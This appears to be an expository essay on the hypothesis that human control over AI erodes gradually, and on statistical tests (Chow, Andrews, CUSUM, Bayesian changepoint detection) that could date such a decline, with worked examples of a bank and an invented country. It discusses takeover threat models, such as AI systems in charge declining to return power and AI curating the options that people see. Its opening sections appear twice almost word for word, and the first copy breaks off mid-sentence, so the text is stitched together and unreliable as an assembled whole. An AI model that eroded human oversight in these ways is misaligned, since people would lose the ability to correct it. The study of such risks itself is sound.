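# Detecting in real time whether human control over AI is eroding

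## What gradual loss of control means and what detecting it requires

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces them, without any coordinated seizure of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues introduced the term in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Most earlier writing on AI catastrophe dealt with a sudden event in which an AI system escapes its operators and takes power.

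Human control here means people's ability to change what a system or institution does, whether or not they use that ability. It could shrink for years while elections, companies and courts carried on as before. Whether anyone could recognise the loss while it was happening, and early enough to respond, depends on what people lose, when the loss begins and how long a remedy takes.

### The argument

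Kulveit and colleagues begin with why institutions serve people at all, however imperfectly. One reason is that people deliberately influence them by voting and choosing what to buy. Another is that institutions depend on people. A company needs workers and customers, a film studio needs writers and an audience, and a government needs taxpayers, as well as soldiers and police officers who will follow orders. An institution that depends on people's cooperation has a reason to treat them tolerably well, and they can bargain by threatening to withhold it.

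AI weakens that dependence. If AI systems do most work better or more cheaply than people, employers need fewer workers, and households with less income have less influence, as customers, over what companies produce. A state funded by taxes on AI companies' profits instead of wages has less reason to listen to its citizens. If machines do the work of the police and the army, a government can stay in power even when human soldiers would have refused to fire on a crowd. In culture, AI-generated material can crowd out what people make and exploit people's weaknesses. All of this can happen without anyone intending it, because a firm that keeps people in jobs that AI does more cheaply loses business to firms that don't, and competing governments face similar pressure.

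When people lose influence in one domain, they also become less able to resist losing it in others. Workers who lose their income would normally turn to the state for help, but by then the state may need them less too. Companies that grow richer can buy political influence and shape what people read and watch, and changes in what people believe affect how they vote and what they buy. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need.

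On this account, people might not notice the loss of control because it could happen without a jump in AI capabilities or an obvious malfunction. Each time AI replaces people, somebody gets a cheaper or better service. The economy and the state may also become too fast and intricate for people to follow, so that even the officials nominally in charge could not tell what had changed. Noticing is harder still because, as the argument about culture implies, AI is also changing the media and public debate through which people would learn of the loss.

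### Control, use and delegation

People often delegate decisions without losing control, so how much they delegate is a poor measure of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided that the outcome is not a foregone conclusion, as the sunrise is. To be in control, people must be able to set goals and later change them. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They also need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which the paper calls requisite variety, a term from cybernetics. Finally, the goals of an organisation's parts must be compatible enough that the parts do not work against one another.

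One of their examples is an office thermostat that keeps the temperature within two degrees of 20°C. The people in the office have delegated the task completely and may not think about it for years. They still have control because they can feel when the room is cold and turn the dial, and if the thermostat breaks, they can replace it or open a window.

Another of their examples is a delivery company that hands its route planning to an AI service. In the first year, its dispatchers check the routes and could still plan them by hand. Ten years later, the dispatchers have left, and what the drivers once knew about back gates and loading bays exists only in the supplier's software. The company has also promised customers delivery times that no human planner could meet. The managing director can still order that every driver finish by six, but nobody at the company can judge whether the new plan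 is good, or produce another if the supplier refuses. Parcels arrive on time, customers are happy, and the company uses the software exactly as much as it did in the first year, so an observer tracking use, delegation or satisfaction would have seen no sign that control was declining.

The example also shows why a claim about "human control" needs to specify who has control and over what. The director has lost control over routes but can still close the business, while the drivers perhaps never had control over either. Chin and colleagues argue more generally that control is relative to who holds it and at what level, and that people can lose it without any AI gaining it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that deciding which forms of influence matter, and whose interests count, is partly a moral judgement. A statistic cannot settle that, and two observers with the same data could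 disagree about whether a decline has begun because they care about different decisions.

### Onset, recognition and the point of no return

The onset is the date when human control begins to decline. Recognition is the date when informed observers broadly agree that the decline has begun. The point of no return is the date after which people cannot recover the control they have lost.

The idea of dating AI risk by a point of no return owes much to two posts that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2020, when people planning careers in AI safety were arguing about "timelines", or forecasts of when AI would reach some level of ability. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo argued that they should focus instead on the day when people who want to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day could come years before any AI system holds political power. In one of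 Kokotajlo's examples, a superhuman system is still confined, but rivals are about to build their own and there is no time to persuade them of the danger. In another, persuasion tools have damaged public reasoning so badly that no government will take the matter seriously. The example closest to gradual disempowerment involves only weak, narrow AI systems, which are spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition to slowing down or keeping AI out of positions of power is already too strong.

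Kokotajlo's definition is narrower than the one above, since it concerns the influence of people who work on AI risk, whereas the point of no return for human control concerns people generally. Kokotajlo also concedes that it "probably won't literally be a day" and that the loss may have started already. The concession matters, I would have thought obviously, for any attempt at measurement: 

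## What gradual loss of control means and what detecting it requires

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces them, without any coordinated seizure of power. The term comes from *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the hypothesis. Most earlier writing on AI catastrophe dealt with an AI system suddenly escaping its operators' control and taking power.

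Human control here means people's ability to change what a system or institution does, whether or not they use that ability. It could shrink for years while elections, companies and courts carried on as before. Whether anyone could recognise the loss as it happened, and early enough to respond, depends on what people lose, when the loss begins and how long a remedy takes.

### The argument

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why institutions serve people, however imperfectly. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people. A company needs workers and customers. A government needs taxpayers, as well as soldiers and police officers who will follow orders. A film studio needs writers and an audience. An institution that depends on people's cooperation has a reason to treat them tolerably well, and people who can withhold it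 can bargain.

AI weakens that dependence. If AI systems do most work better or more cheaply than people, employers need fewer workers, and households with less income have less influence, as customers, over what companies produce. A state funded by taxes on AI companies' profits instead of wages has less reason to listen to its citizens. If machines do the work of the police and the army, a government can stay in power even when human soldiers would have refused to fire on a crowd. In culture, AI-generated material can crowd out what people make and exploit people's weaknesses. All of this can happen without anyone intending it, because a firm that keeps people in jobs that AI does more cheaply loses business to firms that don't, and competing governments face similar pressure.

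Losses in one domain also weaken resistance in the others. Workers who lose their income would normally turn to the state for help, but by then the state may need them less too. Companies with growing wealth can buy political influence and shape what people read and watch. When people's beliefs change, so do their votes and purchases. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need.

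On this account, people might not notice the loss of control because it could happen without a jump in AI capabilities or an obvious malfunction. Each time AI replaces people, somebody gets a cheaper or better service. The economy and the state may also become too fast and complex for people to follow, so that even the officials nominally in charge could not tell what had changed. As the argument about culture implies, AI is also changing the media and public debate through which people would learn of the loss.

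### Control, use and delegation

People often delegate decisions without losing control, so the amount they delegate is a poor measure of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided that the outcome is not a foregone conclusion, like the sunrise. To be in control, people must be able to set goals and later change them. They also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with obstacles, which the paper calls requisite variety, a term from cybernetics. Finally, the goals of an organisation's parts must fit together well enough that the parts do not work against one another.

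One of the paper's examples is an office thermostat that keeps the temperature within two degrees of 20°C. The people in the office have delegated the task completely and may not think about it for years. They still have control, because they can feel when the room is cold, turn the dial, and replace the device if it breaks.

Chin and colleagues also describe a delivery company. Suppose such a company hands its route planning to an AI service. In the first year, its dispatchers check the routes and could still plan them by hand. Ten years later, the dispatchers have left, and what the drivers once knew about back gates and loading bays exists only in the supplier's software. The company has also promised its customers delivery times that no human planner could meet. The managing director can still order every driver to finish by six, but nobody at the company can judge whether the new plan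 is good, or produce another if the supplier refuses. Parcels arrive on time, customers are happy, and the company uses the software exactly as much as it did in the first year. Someone tracking use, delegation or satisfaction over those ten years would have seen no decline.

A claim about "human control" must also specify who has control and over what. The director has lost control over routes but can still close the business, and the drivers may never have had control over either. Chin and colleagues argue more generally that control is relative to who holds it and at what level, and that people can lose it without any AI gaining it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that deciding which forms of influence matter, and whose interests count, is partly a normative judgement. Two observers with the same data could therefore disagree about whether control has begun to decline because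 they care about different decisions.

### Onset, recognition and the point of no return

The onset is the date when human control begins to decline. Recognition is the date when informed observers broadly agree that the decline has begun. The point of no return is the date after which people can no longer recover the control they have lost.

The idea of dating AI risk by a point of no return owes much to two posts that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2020, when people planning careers in AI safety were arguing about "timelines", meaning forecasts of when AI would reach some level of ability. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo argued that people who want to reduce AI risk should focus instead on the day they lose the ability to reduce it significantly, which could come years before any AI system holds political power. In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still confined,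 but rivals are about to build their own and there is no time to persuade them of the danger. In another, persuasion tools have damaged public reasoning so badly that no government will take the risk seriously. The example closest to gradual disempowerment involves only weak, narrow AI systems, which work throughout the economy and earn so much money that political opposition to slowing down, or to keeping AI out of positions of power, is already too strong to overcome.

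This definition is narrower than the one above because it concerns the influence of people who work on AI risk, rather than people generally. Kokotajlo also allows that this influence might be lost gradually over several years, and that the loss may have already started. People could lose the ability to recover one kind of control, such as control over how banks decide on loans, long before they lose another, so a single date for the point of no return is shorthand for a range of dates.

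In the interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American research organisation RAND, suggests three reasons why a loss of control might become permanent: the AI systems in charge would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take it, and removing AI from every decision process it was part of would be costly and complicated. People's present influence is a poor guide to these obstacles, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* scores that influence separately from the probability that people lose it for good.

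A leading indicator changes before the decline it is meant to track, a coincident indicator changes at the same time, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. At the delivery company, a cut in the budget for training dispatchers would be a leading indicator. A yearly trial in which staff try to plan a day's routes without the software would be a coincident one. Profits would be a lagging one, because they might not fall until the supplier, confident that the company depended on its software, raised its price.

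Economic growth may lag by much more. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo points out that AI capabilities would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, each after its own delay, and that nobody has shown the delays to be similar. Speeding up the world economy takes new products and factories, while gaining political influence might take one very capable and very expensive system. Kokotajlo draws a parallel with European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth picked up strongly only around 1850, about 150 years too late to serve as a warning. Kokotajlo does not rely heavily on this one analogy, and grants that with AI, faster growth could come before the point of no return.

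### A timeline with numbers

Take an invented country in which the onset falls in January 2030 and the point of no return in January 2040. The people there have ten years, though they do not know it. The detection lag, which is the time from onset until an indicator or test signals it, is five years. One of those five is publication lag, the time from the period a figure describes until the figure is available to the public. The signal therefore comes in January 2035. Experts argue for four years over whether it means anything, so recognition comes in January 2039. New laws, retraining and the replacement of systems take three years more and have their effect in January 2042, two years too late. The condition that the country has failed to meet is

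detection lag + time to reach agreement + time to act ≤ time from onset to point of no return,

and here 5 + 4 + 3 = 12, against 10.

Halving the detection lag would cut the total to nine and a half years, which just fits within the time available. Shortening the argument among experts from four years to eighteen months would have the same effect. Reaching agreement a month sooner helps as much as using better statistics to cut a month from detection.

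Assuming a fixed time to act is optimistic, however, because the people who must do the repairs keep losing skills and authority. Suppose repair would take two years if it began at the onset, and three months longer for each year of delay. With the halved detection lag, work begins in July 2036, six and a half years after the onset, and takes a little over three years and seven months. It ends in mid-February 2040, about six weeks late, so halving the lag is no longer enough.

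A government could also act on the signal without waiting for agreement, which would save all four years. But it would be acting at real expense on evidence that many experts dispute, with some chance that nothing is wrong.

### Would people notice, and could they measure it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, gives reasons to expect the stage of agreement to go badly. The essay is about the arrival of AI with general, human-like ability, but its argument also applies to a slow loss of control. It draws on a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Of eight groups of three students, five neither reacted nor reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. In later versions, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with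 two actors who feigned indifference. Yudkowsky attributes this to people hiding their worry while they check whether others look worried. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody risks looking foolish by leaving. Katja Grace's reply (2021) restates the claim as a prediction that no development in AI will be clear enough to make open alarm socially acceptable.

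If that is right, people in a country with good indicators in 2035 could still spend the next four years waiting for someone respectable to react first. A slow decline may be even harder to respond to than the smoke, because over ten years people also forget what things were like before.

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, RAND researchers Moon and Boudreaux (2026) are more hopeful about measurement. They agree that no widely accepted metrics exist, but derive some from a mathematical model of group decisions. They reason that each act of delegation may be sensible and only the total harmful, and that researchers can count the total. In the interview, Boudreaux names three trends to follow: the override rate (the share of AI recommendations or actions that people reject or alter), the time people have to decide, and the range of matters on which an AI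 system may decide. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) likewise recommends methods akin to time-series forecasting or longitudinal studies for military systems, once researchers have formally defined what they are looking for.

Both are still proposals. An override rate can fall because people have stopped checking, or because the AI has improved and there is less to correct. Boudreaux also describes a way of losing control that a count of overrides would not show, in which the AI chooses the options people see, so they cannot reject its recommendation in favour of an alternative they have never heard of. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making.

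### Does the argument have a convincing mechanism?

Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that the smooth decline would happen. In Jedlička's reading, Kulveit and colleagues, along with Atoosa Kasirzadeh in a related scenario, assume that technology sets the course and society passively adjusts. Every feedback loop in these accounts makes matters worse. Yet disruptive technology has repeatedly met organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812 to the strikes and hunger strikes over AI of the last few years. Beliefs about a technology can also change its course, much as depositors who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. The decline would not be uniform either, because the United States, China and the European Union differ so much in how they regulate AI and protect workers. Jedlička expects branching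 paths, and possibly a "social singularity", a point at which people's reactions to the AI they anticipate become powerful enough to redirect its development.

The complaint about passive publics is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues say little about how people would organise, but they explain why organising would become less effective over time, since a strike or a tax revolt works only on someone who needs the strikers or the taxes. Jedlička's own cases fit that explanation. Jedlička notes that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. The Writers Guild of America, whose 2023 strike Jedlička also cites, won rules on the use of AI from studios that still needed writers. Although these cases are good evidence that people will resist, we can infer little from them about what happens once employers and governments no longer need those people, because no earlier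 machine could replace people in so many kinds of work at once.

Several of Jedlička's mechanisms would speed the loss or make it harder to reverse. Early technical choices become hard to undo. Workers whose livelihoods depend on AI companies may form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" who defend them, and people may grow attached to AI companions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a more specific chain. In that chain, AI systems allocate resources to whatever is most salient, and human deliberation comes to be seen as a drawback because it is slow. Each time the systems bypass people, institutions lose some of their capacity for judgement, until people can still vote but can no longer contest a decision. This is a mechanism, but it has the feature Jedlička objects to: each step makes the next one easier, and nothing in the chain counteracts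 the loss.

The critique is stronger on timing and on differences between countries. If people mobilise while institutions still depend on them, they may stop the decline, and anger over lost jobs could push a government to act well before experts agree that control is eroding. Observers could also compare countries that adopt AI quickly with those that adopt it slowly. Competition might eliminate those differences, and neither side of the dispute estimates how quickly.

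Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before sudden unrest interrupts them, just as past revolutions often surprised even their participants. This makes the indicators hard to interpret. Ten years without unrest would be consistent with a gradual loss of control that continues, with one that unrest later interrupts, and with a population that had kept its control and saw no reason to protest.

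## Statistical tests for a change in a trend, and how long they take

An indicator such as the override rate rises and falls from month to month even when nobody has changed how they work. Three low months in a row may be chance, or they may be the start of a structural break, a lasting change in the level, trend or variability of a series. Statisticians can look for a break in a finished set of data, or they can test each figure as it arrives and raise an alarm once the evidence is strong enough. Only the second method is designed for real-time use, but it grew out of the same ideas as the first.

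Suppose loan officers at a bank override an average of 8% of an AI system's recommendations each month, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a monthly figure from the average) of one percentage point. A lasting fall to 7% is then a shift of one standard deviation. Assume for now that each month's figure is independent of the one before and follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

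### Looking back for a break

Gregory Chow's test, from 1960, needs a date fixed in advance. The analyst fits one model to all the data, which might be a straight line or just an average, then fits separate models before and after the date. The test statistic is

F = [(S₁ − S₂) / k] ÷ [S₂ / (n − m)]

where S₁ is the sum of squared errors from the single fit, S₂ is the sum from the two separate fits, k is the number of coefficients that may change at the break, n is the number of observations and m is the number of coefficients in the two fits together. Two fits nearly always leave smaller errors than one. A large F means that the improvement is too big to put down to noise.

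The break date in a Chow test has to be chosen without looking at the data. *Parameter Instability in Linear Models* gives the example of the 1974 oil shock, which economists associate with a slowdown because they have already seen output slow after it. A Chow test at 1974 is therefore very weak evidence of a break. It would be the same mistake to see on a graph that override rates fell after a new AI model came out, and then test for a break at the release date.

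Richard Quandt suggested in 1960 that analysts should instead run the test at every possible date and take the largest result. Nobody then knew how large that result would be by chance. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) worked this out for a wide class of models. The critical value has to be higher when many dates are searched, because the largest of many results is more likely to be high by chance. For a single coefficient, the 1% critical value is 12.16 in Hansen's 2012 lecture *Structural Breaks*, whereas it would be 6.63 if the date were fixed in advance. If the bank has five years of data and the override rate averaged 8% for the first 48 months and 7% for the last 12, the statistic at the true date is about 9.6. This is significant at the 1% level if the analyst had a good independent reason to choose that date, but not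 if the analyst had to search for it.

Even the higher threshold is too low in small samples. Hansen applied the test to a forecasting model of American economic growth with seven coefficients and quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The usual large-sample formula gave a p-value of 0.008, meaning that chance would produce a result this extreme less than once in a hundred times. When Hansen instead simulated the results chance would produce, the p-value rose to 0.106, so the evidence for a break was no longer significant. A company that has logged overrides monthly for five years has only 60 observations, compared with about 200 in Hansen's data.

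In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. With three unknown break dates, the number of regressions needed to try every combination grows with the cube of the sample size. Their method reduces this to the square. A simpler way is to find one break, split the data there and test each part again. For anyone who mainly wants the latest break, Hansen suggests testing the full sample first, then only the data after each break found, until the test no longer rejects stability.

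### Why the latest break is the hardest to find

None of these searches works well close to the ends of the data. If the candidate date is two months before the end, the "after" average uses only two figures, and one odd month can make the difference look large. Analysts therefore trim the sample by excluding break dates near either end. The manual entry for Stata's *estat sbsingle*, a command that runs the test, cites Andrews's recommendation to exclude 15% at each end when the researcher has no better basis for choosing. With ten years of monthly data, that excludes break dates in the most recent eighteen months.

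Suppose the bank had ten years of stable figures when its officers began to lose control. The search includes the true date only once it falls within the first 85% of the data, when the series is 120 ÷ 0.85, or about 141, months long. That is about 21 months after the onset. After twenty stable years, the wait would be about 42 months. Although a long stable history is normally an advantage, here it lengthens the wait because the search excludes a fixed percentage of the data. The analyst could discard the oldest data or trim less, but this would make the estimates noisier or raise the critical value. A large recent break can still raise the statistic at the last permitted date, but Hansen warns that these tests have low power near the end of the sample, meaning they usually miss such a break.

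Andrews later designed a test for a change in the last few observations. It compares how badly the old model fits them with how badly it fits every earlier stretch of the same length. Hansen tried two versions of the test on the last three years of the growth data, at eight forecasting horizons. One of the sixteen p-values was below 0.05, about what chance would produce, and Hansen saw no evidence of instability. The test needs many earlier stretches, but if the bank compares its latest year with the rest of a five-year record, it has only four earlier years that do not overlap.

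### Testing as the data arrive

Rerunning a backward-looking test every month is an unreliable way to monitor an indicator, because a test repeated indefinitely will report a nonexistent break with probability one, as Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996) pointed out in *Monitoring Structural Change*. A test at the 5% level is meant to be wrong one time in twenty when used once. Each repetition adds another chance of error, and a random sum eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of its usual size. Chu and colleagues instead raise the threshold for an alarm as data accumulate, which keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm near a chosen value, such as 5%. Such a test can be slow to detect a change that comes late. In simulations of late changes by Leisch, Hornik and Kuan (2000), tests based on a moving window of recent data compared favourably with one of Chu and colleagues' procedures.

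The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, accepts that false alarms will happen and controls how often. Each month the analyst turns the new figure into a score Z, which is the natural logarithm of how probable the figure would be after the change divided by how probable it would be without one. A positive score is evidence of a change, and a negative score is evidence against. The running total W starts at zero and follows the recursion

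W(n) = max(0, W(n − 1) + Z(n)).

The test raises an alarm when the running total, W, reaches a threshold. W can never fall below zero, so years of normal figures cannot push it far down and delay the detection of a real change.

For the bank, let x be the number of standard deviations by which a month's figure lies below 8%, and let d be the shift the analyst wants to detect. With normally distributed data, the score is Z = dx − d²/2. If d = 1 and four monthly figures are 7.8%, 8.5%, 6.6% and 7.1%, the scores are −0.3, −1.0, 0.9 and 0.4. W stays at 0 for the first two months, then rises to 0.9 and 1.3. The last two months have raised W, but it is still far too low to signal a change.

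### How long the alarm takes

Page judged a procedure partly by its false-alarm interval, the average time it runs before it signals a change when nothing has changed. A low threshold catches a real change quickly and also produces frequent false alarms. According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, Lorden showed in 1971 how the two are related. Setting the threshold at the natural logarithm of the desired false-alarm interval guarantees an interval at least that long, and the average delay is then approximately

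delay ≈ ln(false-alarm interval) ÷ information per observation.

This rule is a first-order approximation that becomes more accurate as the false-alarm interval gets longer, and in the limit of very long intervals, no procedure has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. George Moustakides later proved that a correctly tuned CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay at any false-alarm interval, provided the analyst knows how the data behave before and after the change.

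The information per observation is the average score after the change. For the bank, x averages d after the change, so the score dx − d²/2 averages d²/2, which is half the square of the shift measured in standard deviations. Each month adds that much evidence on average, and the alarm goes off when the total reaches ln(false-alarm interval).

The amount of evidence per observation varies between applications. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses the same rule to find the point where a language model starts making things up. Its signals provide about 3.5 units of evidence per token (a word or piece of a word), so the theoretical minimum delay is one or two tokens. The bank gets half a unit per month if the override rate falls by a full standard deviation.

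Suppose the bank accepts one false alarm every ten years (120 months) on average. The natural logarithm of 120 is 4.79. A shift of one standard deviation provides 0.5 units of information a month, so the delay is 4.79 ÷ 0.5, or about 10 months. A shift of half a standard deviation, from 8% to 7.5%, provides only 0.125 units a month, so the delay is four times as long, about 38 months.

Combining several indicators can make up for small shifts in each. If four independent indicators each shift by half a standard deviation in the same month, their information totals 4 × 0.125 = 0.5 a month, and a test that combines them takes about 10 months again. Real indicators of human control are unlikely to be independent, since a busy quarter might reduce overrides, checking time and complaints together. If every pair of the four has a correlation of 0.5, the information falls to 0.2 a month and the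 delay rises to about 24 months.

These figures are somewhat pessimistic. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) gives a more accurate formula, which subtracts a constant from the logarithm before dividing. The constant matters a good deal when the interval between false alarms is as short as 120 months. David Siegmund's standard approximation suggests that a threshold of 4.79 would give a false alarm only about once in 750 months when the test looks for a shift of one standard deviation. The bank could therefore lower the threshold until false alarms came once every 120 months, which would cut the average delays to about 6 months for the larger shift and 16 for the smaller. The first-order rule is still a good guide to how much harder one change is to detect than another. Individual delays also vary a lot. At the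 threshold of 4.79, their standard deviation is roughly 6 months for the larger shift and 25 for the smaller.

In a simulation from the survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), the average moves by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations, a shift too small to see by eye. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detects it 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have been faster, but it raises a false alarm at observation 112. The survey notes that 60 observations take two months if they come daily. With monthly figures they would take five years. Detection in this run was also faster than average, since the mean delay at a threshold of 2 is nearer 250 observations when the CUSUM statistic starts from zero.

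Publishing figures more often does not necessarily help detect a change sooner. If most of the noise comes from chance in individual loan decisions, replacing a monthly figure with four weekly ones makes each about twice as noisy and adds no information, whereas recording more decisions would.

### A running probability instead of an alarm

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, replace the alarm with probabilities for the run length, the time since the last change, which are updated at every observation. When a new figure arrives, each possible run either continues, and its length grows by one, or ends, and the length drops to zero. The analyst sets beforehand the probability of a change in any one month, called the hazard rate. For each possible run length, the method calculates how well the data from that run would have predicted the new figure, multiplies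 this by the probability that the run continued, or that it ended, and rescales the results to add up to one.

The output might be a 30% probability that the bank's override rate changed within the past year. This is more useful to a manager than hearing nothing until an alarm, and the analyst does not need to know the size of the shift in advance. The hazard rate has much the same role as the threshold in CUSUM. If changes come once in 120 months on average, the evidence for a change in one particular month has to reach about 4.8 units, close to ln(120), before that change is as probable as no change at all. Somebody who thinks a loss of control is unlikely will need more data than somebody who expects one, and the two could disagree for years about the same data.

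Adams and MacKay assume that the observations within a run are independent and that the values before and after a change are unrelated. They tried the method on measurements from drilling a well, on daily Dow Jones returns from 1972 to 1975, and on fatal explosions in coal mines between 1851 and 1962. The method suits abrupt jumps but not a slow decline, where no single month separates one stable run from another.

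### Slow drift

The hypothesis of gradual disempowerment predicts a slow decline. Suppose that from the onset the override rate falls by s standard deviations every month. After t months the shift is st, and the information in that month's figure is (st)²/2. Over the first n months the total is

(s²/2) × (1² + 2² + … + n²) ≈ s²n³/6.

The alarm needs a total of ln(false-alarm interval), so

n ≈ [6 ln(false-alarm interval) / s²]^(1/3).

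With s = 0.05 and a false-alarm interval of 120 months, the delay is the cube root of 6 × ln(120) / 0.05², which is between 22 and 23 months. By then the override rate has fallen from 8% to about 6.9%. Half of the evidence arrives in the last five months, so an observer would see very little during the first year and a half. If the drift is half as fast, the delay rises to about 36 months.

The theory behind this comes from Liang and colleagues, who replace the constant information per observation with a growth function, the total information accumulated by a given time after the change. To first order, the delay is the time this function takes to reach ln(false-alarm interval). The calculation for the bank assumes that the bank's figures were stable before the onset, with a known average and spread, that they then drift in a straight line with a known slope, and that the noise stays independent,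 normal and constant in size. If the slope is unknown, the procedure can try a range of slopes over a window of recent months. Liang and colleagues proved that this reaches the same delay in the limit of long false-alarm intervals.

A change that speeds up is easier to catch. When the information grows exponentially, *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes* (2023) finds that the delay depends only on the logarithm of the logarithm of the false-alarm interval. If the change fades instead, a monitor may miss it entirely. For example, overrides might fall when new software arrives and then gradually rise again. If the information in each month shrinks in inverse proportion to the time since the change, the total grows too slowly for these guarantees to hold.

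The table gives the first-order delays in months for two false-alarm intervals.

| Change in the indicator | One false alarm in 120 months | One in 1,200 months |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden shift of 1 standard deviation | 10 | 14 |
| Sudden shift of 0.5 | 38 | 57 |
| Drift of 0.05 a month | 23 | 26 |
| Drift of 0.016 a month | 48 | 55 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection of the faster drift by only three months, because evidence is accumulating quickly by the time the alarm is near. The slowest drift in the table, a fall of about 0.2 percentage points a year at the bank, takes 48 months to detect. Adding the year before the figures are published gives the five-year detection lag in the invented country whose people acted two years too late.

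### What breaks the tests

Most social and economic data violate the assumption that each month is independent of the last. If loan officers were unusually cautious in March, they probably still are in April. This autocorrelation makes a run of low months weaker evidence than it looks. If the correlation between neighbouring months is 0.5, halving with each additional month, each new month carries only a third of the information about a lasting shift, and the 10-month delay becomes about 29. If an analyst ignores the correlation, alarms will still come quickly, but many more of them will be false. In the extreme case, shocks never fade and the series is a random walk, which can appear to have a clear break in trend even when the underlying process hasn't changed.

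Revisions affect the latest figures most, and those figures contain the evidence of a new change. If the error in a provisional figure is as large as the normal monthly noise, the variance doubles and the information halves, so a 10-month detection delay approaches 20 months while the figures stay provisional. Today's corrected data cannot show that people could have spotted a past change early, because they did not have those data at the time.

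Testing many indicators separately multiplies the false alarms. If twenty independent indicators each raise a false alarm every 120 months on average, there will be a false alarm about every six months. To get back to one in 120 months overall, each test must average only one in 2,400 months. This raises the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from about 10 months to 16, which is tolerable. It is harder to correct for indicators that analysts looked at, found uninteresting and never mentioned.

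Changes in definition can look like changes in behaviour. Suppose the bank extends its AI system to small, routine loans. Officers override only 2% of recommendations on these loans, which come to make up a fifth of all cases. The overall rate falls from 8% to 6.8%, more than one standard deviation, although every officer treats every kind of loan as before. This is a composition effect, a change in an average caused by a change in who or what is measured. A good test will detect the fall promptly. The bank can remove the effect by tracking each type of loan separately, if it recorded the types from the beginning.

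The biggest difficulty in measuring human control may be the lack of a period before the change that can serve as a baseline. *Monitoring Cointegrating Polynomial Regressions* (Knorre, Wagner and Grupe, 2020), like the earlier work of Chu and colleagues, estimates normal behaviour from a calibration period known, or at least assumed, to be free of structural change. Even when that assumption is true, a short calibration period gives a poor baseline. An average over twelve months has a standard error of 0.29 standard deviations, more than half the size of the smaller shift at the bank. *Average Run Length to False Alarm for Surveillance Schemes* (Gordon and Pollak, 1997) shows how to design monitoring when the baseline is only partly known, but the method still requires observations from before the change.

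If the decline has already begun during the calibration period, the test treats part of it as normal. For example, a measure might start to drift down by 0.05 standard deviations a month two years before monitoring begins, and the analyst might calibrate on those two years. The baseline would then be more than half a standard deviation too low. Even under ideal conditions, the alarm would come about 36 months after the drift began, compared with 23 months if the analyst had known the true baseline. Many measures of AI use have this problem because there are no records from before the AI system arrived. An override rate can only be recorded once there is a system to override, and the officers may have started to rely on it in the first week.

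### Detecting, dating and explaining a change

An alarm shows, at best, that something changed. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001), a review that uses American productivity as its example, treats testing for a break and estimating its date as separate problems. Analysts usually estimate the date by trying every candidate and choosing the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. Plotted against the candidate date, this sum forms a sharp V when the break is large, but the curve is nearly flat when the break is small, so many dates fit almost equally well.

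A formula by Bai, set out in Hansen's lecture, gives a 90% confidence interval for the date of a break. For a simple shift in the average with independent errors, the interval extends 7.7 ÷ d² observations either side of the estimated date, where d is the size of the shift in standard deviations. For the bank, that is about 8 months either side if the override rate fell by one standard deviation, and 31 months if it fell by half of one. The formula does not include the total number of observations. More years of data improve the estimate of the shift's size but do little to narrow down its date, because only observations close to the break help with that.

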